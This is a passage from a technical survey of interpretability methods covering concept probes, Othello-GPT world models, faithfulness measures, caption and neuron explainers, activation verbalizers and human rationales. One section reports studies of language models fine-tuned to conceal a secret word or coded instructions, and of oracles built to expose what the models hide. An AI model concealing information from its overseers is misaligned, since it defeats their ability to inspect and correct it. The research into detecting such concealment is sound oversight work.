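which leaves an activation *h′* with no component along *w*. A model may hold the same concept in several directions, so they trained a new linear probe on the altered activations, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's final step, which predicts words.

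Deleting any directions might do damage, so they also deleted an equal number of random ones for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly.

| Deleted property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Directions deleted | Words correct after deletion | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
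| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify the start of a phrase more accurately than a word's grammatical role. Yet deleting phrase boundaries did not harm BERT's word prediction, while deleting coarse parts of speech lowered its accuracy by about 32 points, far more than the random deletion did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to the damage from deletion, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate one. The result for grammatical role is hard to interpret because deleting it removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing that many ruins word prediction whichever dimensions they are.

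The result for phrase boundaries applies only to BERT's last step, since earlier layers may already have used the boundaries. It also depends on the task, and in these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell from 57.7 per cent to 56.9 when they deleted information about phrase starts, and to 56.2 when they deleted information about phrase ends instead. These drops are small, but larger than those from random deletion.

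Like TCAV, deletion can also mislead if the probe has found the wrong concept. In the two-number example, a wolf on snow has the activation (1, 1) and a wolf score of 2. Deleting the contaminated vector for "long snout", (0.71, 0.71), changes the activation to (0, 0) and the score to 0. It looks as if the model needed the snout, but the deletion removed the snow. An analyst should therefore test a vector on atypical pictures before testing whether the model uses it.

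Elazar and colleagues tried to detect such side effects by giving BERT the deleted labels back as extra input and retraining its last step. With coarse parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.3 per cent, which suggests that losing the labels explains the damage. With grammatical roles, it recovered only to 73.8 per cent, so the deletion had removed other information as well. This check would be inconclusive for the snow model, because a retrained last step could learn to recognise wolves by the snout labels. The deletion method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so a model could still use a concept that it represents non-linearly.

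### Black and white, or mine and yours

A probe can also fail to detect a concept that the model depends on, if the model represents it in other terms. The best-known case involves Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal next moves from lists of moves alone, without giving it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, the move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. For a version trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves, the rate on ordinary games was 0.02 per cent, so it had not simply memorised the games.

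Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT tracked the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares in every layer. This was not much better than the best linear probe on a network with random weights, which was wrong on 26.7 per cent. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. They were wrong on about a quarter of squares when trained on a random network, so they could not have computed the board state on their own. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board non-linearly.

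Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the label for each disc, from "black" or "white" to "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. In their tests, linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with the new labels, compared with about 75 per cent with the old ones.

Let *m* be 1 for a disc that belongs to the current player and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe can't compute this product from *m* and *t* because it can only add weighted numbers. A probe with a hidden layer can compute it, which is how it could report colours accurately from a model that stores ownership.

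Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. In each of 1,000 positions, they tried to change the owner of one disc by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activation in each layer. If the model used the altered board, it should predict the moves that are legal there. They counted each legal move it missed and each illegal move it predicted as an error. The model averaged 2.72 errors per position without the intervention and 0.10 with it. The more complicated method that Li and colleagues had used with their non-linear probes averaged 0.12 errors.

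Some of the model's attention heads also attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which fits the same account. Nanda and colleagues found another, unexpected concept, a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it for one such disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. People see black and white discs, so those labels seem natural. For a model that has to predict both players' moves, "mine" and "yours" are more convenient, because the same rule then applies on every turn. These are still human labels, and somebody had to think of them. Researchers who probe the chess program AlphaZero for human chess concepts can likewise miss concepts that nobody has thought of.

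A large gap between linear and non-linear probes is a reason to try other labels, provided the gap disappears on a random network. The analyst can then test the new labels by intervening on the model.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) avoided probes because probes can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how a model represents the board as a whole. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for a linear map to align one model's activations with another's. The aligned activations had a similarity of 93.1 per cent for GPT-2 and Bart trained on random games, and 69.2 per cent for Bart and T5 trained on championship games. High similarity suggests that different models learn similar features of the game, but it doesn't show whether those features represent disc colour, disc ownership or something else.

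### Legal moves before the board

If Othello-GPT first worked out the board and then derived the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer in which their probes got all 64 squares right with the first layer from which the model's final step would already produce the legal moves. From around the middle of the game, the moves often came first, and more often as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required only 90 per cent of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves possible.

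One possible reason is that few squares are empty late in the game, and most of those are legal moves. The model could then find legal moves more simply, for example by combining "empty" with facts about the neighbouring squares.

The board still matters late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues altered discs in positions from the second half of the game, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the model may contain several mechanisms, or that it may make a quick estimate in its early layers and refine it using the board in later ones. Probes and interventions both support the explanation that the model works out the board and then applies the rules, but this explanation leaves out part of what the model does late in the game.

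### Measuring faithfulness without human labels

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues object that many methods assume a trained network's concepts match human expectations. They instead build concept explanations into the network's own computation. Other researchers keep the trained network and use an algorithm to find concepts in its activations without labels. This avoids relying on the labeller's vocabulary, but the resulting explanation can still be unfaithful.

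Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested seven such methods. Each one explains an image category by a handful of concept vectors and a weight for the importance of each. Kumar and Ahuja ask whether a person could get from this explanation to the network's output by simple addition. Their measure, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), predicts the score of category *i* as

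ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁c₁ + αᵢ₂c₂ + … + αᵢₖcₖ

where *c₁* to *cₖ* are the strengths of the category's concepts in the picture and the α's are the stated weights. They then compare the predictions with the network's real scores for all categories. One of their two error measures converts the scores to probabilities and calculates

½ × sum over categories of |p − p̂|

which is 0 if the explanation reproduces the network's probabilities *p* exactly and 1 if the two put all their probability on different categories.

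Earlier measures of faithfulness had serious faults. Some, such as amnesic probing, delete a concept and check whether accuracy drops. Kumar and Ahuja object that it is unclear how to delete one concept without affecting others. They add that the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces, so the network's response to them may be uninformative. Other measures reconstruct the activation from the concepts and then run the original network on the reconstruction, so the network still does most of the computation.

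One test compared SURF with earlier measures on explanations whose quality was known in advance. The perfect explanation used the network's own final weights, a worse one had random importance weights, and the worst had random concepts as well. One earlier measure gave the explanation with random importance weights a perfect score because it ignored the weights. Another rated the completely random explanation above the perfect one on some criteria. SURF's probability error was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importance weights, and 0.883 when the concepts were random too. The explanation with random importance weights still picked the network's top category for 97.5 per cent of pictures, so agreement on the top category can hide large errors elsewhere.

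None of the seven methods was faithful by this measure. With five concepts per category on an object-recognition task, the best was a sparse autoencoder, which learns to describe each set of activations using only a few features. Its probability error was 0.195, so on average it assigned about a fifth of the probability to the wrong categories. Another method, HU-MCD, matched the network's top answer on 99.7 per cent of pictures but had an error of 0.384. Four of the others had errors above 0.6.

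The study did not include concept vectors fitted to human labels, but an analyst could use the formula to score them, since it accepts any vectors and importance weights. The formula applies only to a network's last layer, where the network's computation is also a weighted sum. In earlier layers, the path from concept to answer is non-linear, and Kumar and Ahuja leave extending their measure to those layers for future work.

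## Training and checking explainers that write captions

Unlike a concept probe, which can report only on the concept its builder chose, a caption-style explainer can write about anything. It might mention the snow behind a wolf even if nobody had thought to look for it. But what it writes depends largely on the source of its training text.

### Bird captions learned from descriptions

The explainer in *Generating Visual Explanations* learned from 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, with five human-written sentences per photograph. Hendricks and colleagues stress that these sentences were not collected as explanations. The sentences describe what the birds look like, not why a bird belongs to its species, and are unrelated to the classifier.

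Training combines the explainer's two aims, matching the human sentences and being specific to the species *C*, in a sum that it tries to make as large as possible:

log p(human sentence | image, C) + λ × average of p(C | generated sentence)

A separate network calculates the second term by predicting the species from the generated sentence alone. That network also learned from the human sentences, so human descriptions enter the training twice. If the classifier recognised birds by the branches they sit on, neither term would penalise a caption about beaks.

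The caption also depends heavily on what is typical of the species. Hendricks and colleagues built a "definition" version that received only the species name and wrote the same sentence for every picture of that species. On METEOR, a measure of word overlap with the human sentences, it scored 27.9, slightly above the 27.7 of a version that received only the picture. The full explainer scored 29.2. When they gave the full explainer a photograph of a cliff swallow labelled as a painted bunting, a colourful species, its caption mentioned colours that were not in the photograph.

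Hendricks and colleagues distinguish "introspection", which describes the classifier's workings ("this is a western grebe because filter 2 has a high activation"), from "justification", which gives visible evidence that is compatible with the answer. They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision, and they did not claim to describe how the classifier works.

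### Checking a caption against the picture

A justification should at least be true of the picture. An explainer that has learned that cardinals have black faces can write "black face" without looking. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, added a check called the phrase-critic:

1. The explainer writes 100 candidate sentences about a photograph.
2. A program splits each sentence into phrases such as "red beak".
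3. A model trained on a different image collection finds the region that best fits each phrase and scores the fit.
4. The critic combines the phrases, regions and scores into one score per sentence, and the system keeps the best sentence that is also fluent.

To train the critic, the researchers altered human descriptions, for example by changing "yellow belly" to "yellow beak", and taught it to score the originals higher. Crowdworkers then checked captions for 2,000 photographs. Every phrase was correct in 62.0 per cent of the sentences the critic chose, compared with 52.1 per cent without it. Some errors remained, such as a caption that gave a red beak to a black-beaked bird holding a red fruit.

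"Grounding" in this paper means linking a phrase to a region of the picture. It doesn't link the phrase to the classifier, because the critic never measures how the classifier's output depends on that region. For the wolf classifier that relied on snow, the critic could draw a box around the muzzle and accept "long muzzle". To test whether a bird classifier uses a red beak, an analyst would have to recolour the beak and see whether the score for the species falls. She should also recolour another region of the same size to check whether any alteration would lower the score.

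The system's counterfactual captions have the same gap. One gives the lack of a long flat bill as the reason a bird is not a red-faced cormorant. The system writes this caption by finding the cormorant feature that fits the picture worst and negating it. The caption is not tested by adding a long flat bill to the bird and running the classifier again.

Hendricks and colleagues call these captions rationalizations, the same term used by the researchers who worked on game-playing agents. Readers may still take them as accounts of how the classifier made its decision. Crowdworkers found captions with boxes more informative than captions without them 41.9 per cent of the time, and equally informative 49.3 per cent of the time. The boxes therefore make a caption more convincing without testing whether the classifier used the feature it mentions.

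### Captions for single neurons

Other explainers describe a component of the model instead of a decision. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes captions for single neurons in image networks. For about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, the researchers found the 15 pictures that activated each neuron most and marked the regions responsible. Three people then described what the regions had in common. The resulting 60,000 descriptions trained a model that captions new neurons. Given a neuron's regions *E*, it looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

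log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term is high if a person would likely write *d* about these regions. The second lowers the score of phrases that people write about almost any neuron, such as vague remarks about colour.

These labels depend more on the target model than the bird sentences do, because the network's own activations select the pictures. But the annotators see only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output. They may also pick the wrong common feature. If a neuron in the wolf classifier detected snow, and its top 15 regions all showed paws on snow, an annotator might well write "paws".

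The researchers scored MILAN by its agreement with human descriptions of neurons it had not seen, but treated this only as a sanity check. Some of its mistakes were odd, such as calling a neuron for brass instruments "noodle dishes". The researchers got better evidence by deleting neurons from a network. They trained the network on ten kinds of object, with the correct name written in the corner of half the training pictures. It was right on 58.8 per cent of test pictures with random names in the corner, compared with 69.9 per cent of pictures without the misleading names. MILAN's captions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points, while deleting neurons chosen without captions raised it by less than one point. The captions therefore helped to find neurons through which the written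 names affected the answer. The gain would have been 3.1 points if the researchers had not used the misleading pictures to decide how many neurons to delete.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* replaced the human annotators with GPT-4, which wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 also used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations on various texts, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This scoring is a form of grounding because it compares the explanation with the neuron's behavior instead of with a person's description. Most explanations scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

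*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) showed that even a high score can be misleading. OpenAI's score used ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it most and five chosen at random. If a neuron activates only on "2000" and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", the error would hardly ever affect the score, because random excerpts rarely contain "2001".

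Huang and colleagues took 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8 and had a language model write sentences that fitted them. The neurons activated on only 64 per cent of the matching words and phrases. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The explanations also covered only half of the text that activated the neurons.

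They also tested whether the neurons affect the output in the way the explanations suggest. For a neuron labelled "years", the prompt might be "The year after 2023 is". The researchers replaced the neuron's value with its value from a prompt about a different year, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons controlled the concepts named in the explanations. This may be because a network spreads a concept over many neurons, so replacing one has little effect. OpenAI had acknowledged that its explanations covered only what activates a neuron. A neuron that activates on full stops, for example, might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences.

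### Verbalizers

A verbalizer can describe a whole activation, which may draw on thousands of neurons. The simplest kind, Patchscopes, needs no training or human labels. Researchers copy one activation from the target model into a second run of the same model, at a placeholder in a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and let the model continue the text, so the words come from what the model learned in its ordinary training.

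LatentQA instead trains the verbalizer on answers written by a language model. According to Barez and colleagues, this addresses a weakness of Patchscopes, which gives a model inputs unlike its training data. Activation oracles add the classification and word-prediction tasks, for a total of about a million examples. For classification, *Activation Oracles* turns seven labelled text collections into yes/no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. Word prediction accounts for about 600,000 of the examples.

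In all three tasks, a good reader with the surrounding text could give most of the answers without knowing anything about the target model's internal processing. A verbalizer can do well in training by recovering the text from the activations and answering as that reader would, a strategy researchers call text inversion.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found a further problem with the LatentQA labels. Many of the questions are about details of a complicated prompt that may be hard to retrieve from the activations, so training on them may reward guessing.

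### Answers without any activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verbalizers provide "privileged" information, which an analyst could get only by looking inside the target model. The paper uses a task from earlier work on verbalizers, in which the target model reads a text about a country, such as the United States, and the verbalizer has to name that country's currency.

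Li and colleagues trained their own verbalizers on the LatentQA data. (*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and trained model.) The verbalizer and the target were copies of the same model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy the input text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the share of questions each method answered correctly.

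| Question | Text only | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Average for Llama | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
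| Average for Ministral | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

With Llama, the model that had only the text did as well on average as the trained verbalizer, and with Ministral it did better. The Llama verbalizer did better than the text-only model on the two questions about athletes. The scoring may have helped it, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and the verbalizer had learned to answer briefly.

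The verbalizer did use the activations, since nothing else indicated which country the text was about. But it might have extracted only "United States" from them and supplied "dollar" from its own training. The test can't distinguish this from reading "dollar" in the activations, so a high score is not evidence of privileged information.

### Recovering the text from the activations

This explanation works only if the activations contain enough of the text. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that language models are injective, which implies that the activations do in principle, but a verbalizer also has to be able to extract the text. Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to reconstruct texts from activations, using 8.8 million passages from a search-engine dataset. They applied it to activations from the currency test and similar tests, then gave the reconstructed text and the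 question to an ordinary Llama.

When the reconstruction used the activations for every token, Llama's answers averaged 0.64, the same as the trained verbalizer's. When it used the activation for only one token, the reconstruction was worse, and answers based on it matched Patchscopes on about half the questions. Patchscopes had an advantage here, because the researchers inserted the activation at each layer in turn and counted the answer as correct if any of the outputs contained it. When they allowed Patchscopes only one layer, a Llama trained to answer from text did better on all six questions.

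This shows that a verbalizer *could* answer by first recovering the text, but not that it does. To find out whether the answers draw on the target model's knowledge or the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues needed two models with different knowledge.

### When the target and the verbalizer know different things

PersonaQA is a collection of biographies and interviews about fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. The target model was fine-tuned on these texts, but the verbalizer was not. The target model was then given questions about the people, and the verbalizer had to name their attributes from the target model's activations.

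In the first of three versions, the attributes fitted the person's name, so someone with an Italian-sounding name might well come from Italy. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The table gives averages over the six attributes for Llama.

| Attributes | Who learned them | Text only | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
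|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | Target | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Shuffled | Target | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Made up | Target | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Made up, few options | Target and verbalizer | not tested | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Made up, few options | Verbalizer | not tested | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The trained verbalizer did fairly well when the answer could be guessed from the name, and almost always failed otherwise. Given activations from the target that had learned the shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones, because it was reporting what a person with that name would probably like. Patchscopes scored higher in the shuffled version mostly because of sports and board games, where there are few likely answers and the method has many chances to hit one.

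The zeros for made-up attributes are weaker evidence, because the verbalizer could name a made-up food only by spelling out a word it had never seen.

For the last two rows, Li and colleagues used a new set of 200 people with at most ten possible answers for each attribute, so even a guess among the options would often be right. The verbalizer averaged 0.24 when both models had learned the facts and 0.27 when only the verbalizer had. In the second case, it should have scored zero if it had reported only what the target had learned.

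A simple probe trained on the activations of a target that had learned the facts averaged only 0.25. The facts may therefore be hard to read from the activations, which may explain some of the verbalizer's failures. The experiments also used fairly small models and verbalizers trained only on LatentQA. Still, the last row shows that a verbalizer can attribute information it has learned to a model that lacks it.

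### Three controls for a verbalizer

An analyst can turn these experiments into a checklist:

1. Remove the activations. She puts the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model that has the full input text, and to the verbalizer with nothing inserted at the placeholders. If either does as well as the verbalizer with activations, the test does not show that the verbalizer has learned anything about the target beyond its input.
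2. Substitute another model's activations while keeping the text the same. If the two models differ in the respect she is asking about, the answer should change. A fine-tuned copy of the target is the best substitute, because verbalizers do badly with unrelated models. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbalizer on Llama's activations, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the questions about countries, athletes and so on.
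3. Use a target whose knowledge is known to differ from the verbalizer's. The analyst should include facts that only the target knows and facts that only the verbalizer knows. For the latter, a "correct" answer is a false report about the target.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports several such controls on the published activation oracles for Qwen3, a family of Chinese models that often withhold facts about politically sensitive subjects. An oracle's apparent ability to detect when Qwen was withholding information about Tiananmen Square may not have come from the activations, because the oracle was itself a fine-tuned Qwen and had learned the same facts. On some prompts it revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because its training had loosened the censorship.

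They also varied the second control by taking both sets of activations from the same model in different situations. Qwen worked on problems that either included all the necessary information or left some out, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. The researchers picked 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in its reasoning on both versions. Although the words were identical, their activations could reflect the preceding text. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same verdict in both versions on whether information was missing.

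Another test used places where Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The researchers edited the earlier reasoning so that Qwen would abandon it for a different reason, but kept the words at that point the same. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its explanation, it repeated a keyword from just before those words.

One result was more favourable. Jakkli and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations in a direction associated with pirates, but so slightly that its text hardly changed. The oracle detected the shift, but a language model that read only the text did not. Oracles can therefore pick up some information that is not visible in the text.

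### Secrets that the input does not reveal

The main tests in *Activation Oracles* directly address the charge of text inversion, because they use secrets that are not in the text. Neither the oracle nor its training data was tailored to these tests. One test used 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original Gemma, which had no secret. The paper reports that the oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

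In another test, a version of Llama 3.3 70B followed coded instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified them 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method of that kind. The builders also compared oracles with methods that only prompt the model, for example by having it complete a user's message that begins "The secret is". Oracles did at least as well as these methods on two of the three kinds of secret.

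The oracles' builders also made their own version of PersonaQA with shuffled attributes. The target read only "My name is" and a name. Oracles for three open models scored about 14 per cent on average, and untrained copies about 5 per cent. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35 per cent. The builders argue that the low scores are partly due to the target models. These fine-tuned models answered over 80 per cent of open questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance when asked about the same facts in yes/no form, so they may not have stored the facts robustly.

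These results are good evidence against the view that verbalizers only recover text or repeat what they learned in training. The oracle could not have learned in training which word a particular copy of Gemma was hiding. The results also fit with Li and colleagues' findings, because the oracles had much more varied training than a verbalizer trained on LatentQA alone, and they still failed on most of the fictional people's attributes. But a correct answer shows only that the oracle found information in the target, not how the target uses it. For example, naming "moon" does not explain how Gemma chooses its hints. *Activation Oracles* acknowledges that the method does not expose mechanisms, and that oracles often guess wrongly without expressing doubt.

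Bauer and colleagues tried to fix some of these faults by replacing the LatentQA questions with questions about what the target model goes on to do. A language model reads the target's written reasoning, splits it in two, and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the text of the first. The verbalizer then answers from the activations for the first part. A language model still writes the label, but the label now depends on the target's own behaviour. On a set of tests where 0 means chance, this change alone raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310, and further changes raised it to 0.435.

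They also argue that some negative results came from how people used the oracles. On one test of whether Qwen was deferring to a user's opinion, an oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "No". But the probability it gave to "Yes" was usually higher when "Yes" was correct, with an AUC of 0.83. On questions about why Qwen was about to change course, the oracle's average grade rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it received the last 50 activations instead of one. Qwen itself scored lower than 2.10 with the full text.

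Asking repeatedly also helps. On the secret-word test, 46.6 per cent of an oracle's single answers were right. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only answers that came up at least eight times, 94.3 per cent were right, but only about a fifth of the cases had such an answer. Agreement between answers can't replace the controls, because a verbalizer that relies on its own knowledge may repeat the same wrong answer.

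Bauer and colleagues found that oracles trained for a specific task could match simple linear probes but never clearly beat them. In an early trial, a model trained the same way on the preceding text, without any activations, performed about as well as an oracle, though they don't consider this strong evidence. They expect more from verbalizers trained to reconstruct activations.

In the secret-word tests, the builders could start the oracle from a copy of Gemma that had not yet learned the secret. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that an oracle trained on top of the model hiding the word rarely recovered it. A developer who suspects a model of hiding something may not have an earlier version without the secret, particularly if the behaviour arose early in training.

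## Using human rationales to train or grade explanations

People wrote the bird explainer's training sentences to describe birds, whereas a human rationale is meant to justify an answer. Researchers use rationales for three purposes:

- To grade an explanation, they measure how much its highlights overlap with people's.
- To train an explanation, they adjust the tool that produces it until its highlights resemble people's.
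- To train the model itself, they penalise it for relying on anything that people did not mark. The slogan for this aim is that the model should be "right for the right reasons".

### What annotators highlight

Asking annotators why a text has its label is too open a question, so researchers ask something narrower. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) compares the wordings they use. One group of annotators highlighted the most important words in a film review that would tell someone whether to see the film. Another group, also labelling sentiment, highlighted *all* the words that reflected it. A tool that finds every opinionated word would match the second group's highlights but seem to select too many words when compared with the first group's, whatever the model does.

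Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, studied six collections of English texts with rationales.

| Collection | What the model decides | Share of text in the rationale | Should cover all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Whether a comment contains a personal attack | 19.1% | yes |
| SST | Whether a snippet of a film review is positive | 34.6% | yes |
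| Movie | Whether a full film review is positive | 11.3% | no |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer to a question about a text is true | 22.9% | yes |
| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 24.0% | no |
| E-SNLI | Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, or neither | 25.2% | yes |

For SST, annotators had rated the sentiment of every phrase, and Carton and colleagues used a rule to turn those ratings into highlights, so no one highlighted the text by hand. In WikiAttack, annotators marked the attacks, so a harmless comment has almost no rationale.

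Tan also doubts that people can always give their reasons. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why it does. Psychologists have found that people's reports of their own thinking can be highly inaccurate. In admissions decisions, for example, people may cite legitimate information to justify a preference based on race. A model trained on such decisions could learn the preference, while the rationales would include only the legitimate information. Even when people highlight text honestly, their highlights show which words mattered to them but not how those words led to the answer.

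### Grading by overlap

Grading by overlap rewards agreement with people, and *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) describes a further, practical problem. When a model gives a wrong answer, a faithful explanation should not match the rationale for the right one, so a tool can score higher simply because the model it explains is more accurate. If the evaluator leaves out the wrong answers, tools that explain different models are graded on different texts.

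An alternative is a task that determines the important sentence by definition. The model must decide whether a text contains the answer to a given question. If it does, the sentence with the answer should matter most, and a good explanation should pick it out. Everyone tests their tools on the same two trained models, and only on texts that the model correctly judged to contain the answer.

Rychener and colleagues tested the definition by deleting the answer sentence and running the models again, then deleting everything else instead. Deleting the answer sentence lowered the models' confidence far more. This test checks the benchmark's labels against the models' behaviour, but it identifies only which sentence a model needs, not what the model does with it. Few other tasks have such a sentence. The definition of a negative review, for example, does not determine which words a model must use,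 although an evaluator can still delete words and see how the model's output changes.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two measures turn such deletions into scores for a highlight. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the answer it chose for the whole text. In the version that Carton and colleagues use,

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(whole text) − p(highlight only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(whole text) − p(text without the highlight))

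Sufficiency is high if the highlighted words alone keep the model about as confident as before. Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence without them. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a faithful highlight should do well on both. (ERASER, a widely used benchmark, reports the plain difference for sufficiency, so there a lower number is better.)

Jacovi and Goldberg made up this movie review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose a model labels it negative mainly because "Iran" appeared in many negative reviews during training. An annotator who has to justify the same label highlights "disappointed". The probabilities below are invented.

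| What the model reads | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| The whole review | 0.90 |
| Only "disappointed" | 0.60 |
| Everything except "disappointed" | 0.86 |
| Only "Iran" | 0.88 |
| Everything except "Iran" | 0.54 |
| Nothing | 0.50 |

For the human highlight, "disappointed", sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.70 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04. For "Iran", sufficiency is 0.98 and comprehensiveness is 0.36. An explanation that highlights "Iran" describes this model much better, but it has no overlap with the human rationale.

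The score of 0.70 is only 0.10 higher than the 0.60 an empty highlight would get. Carton and colleagues correct for this by rescaling both measures, using the difference between the model's confidence on the whole text and on no text, which is 0.40 here. On the new scale, "disappointed" scores (0.70 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.25 for sufficiency and 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10 for comprehensiveness, while "Iran" scores 0.95 and 0.90.

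### How human rationales score

Carton and colleagues applied these measures to the human rationales in all six collections, using four kinds of model. The rationales often scored poorly, and their scores depended heavily on the model. In five of the six collections, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, than for simpler models such as logistic regression. Their comprehensiveness was higher for RoBERTa, but still only between 0.3 and 0.5.

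Scores also varied with the answer. RoBERTa labeled WikiAttack comments harmless by default, unless something in the text suggested otherwise. For one harmless comment, the empty human rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0. Rescaling removed most of this distortion and evened out a gap in FEVER between claims that the text supported and those it refuted. In Movie and MultiRC, a gap between the two answers remained after rescaling, so the model's default answer could not explain it.

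A human rationale can score low because the annotator left out something necessary. One FEVER text had to support the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, but the annotator's highlight omitted the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005. In other cases, the rationale was fine but the model did not use it as a person would. One E-SNLI pair had a sentence about a man who sits on a couch and another about a man laying down on it. The rationale was "sits" and "laying", which is enough for a person to see the contradiction. Its comprehensiveness was 0.999 but its sufficiency was 0.002, so the model's prediction depended on those two words but could not be made from them alone.

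A shortened text, like an altered activation, can also be so unusual that the model responds to the oddness instead of the lost information. To separate these effects, Carton and colleagues trained further copies of RoBERTa on rationales alone. In four of the six datasets, these copies classified the shortened texts more accurately than a RoBERTa trained on whole texts. A rationale can therefore seem insufficient partly because the model has never seen fragments. Confidence and accuracy also did not always change in the same direction. In MultiRC, human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85, yet the RoBERTa trained on whole texts answered more accurately when it saw only the rationales.

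Scores can also shift during training. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but both measures kept fluctuating, so a small difference between two explanation tools may come from when training stopped.

Despite these weaknesses, the measures help detect when a model's strategy differs from the human one. If a careful human rationale scores badly after rescaling, and still does after the model has been adapted to fragments, the model probably relies on something the annotators did not mark. An overlap score would instead penalize the explanation tool for not finding the human words.

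### Rationales that models give for themselves

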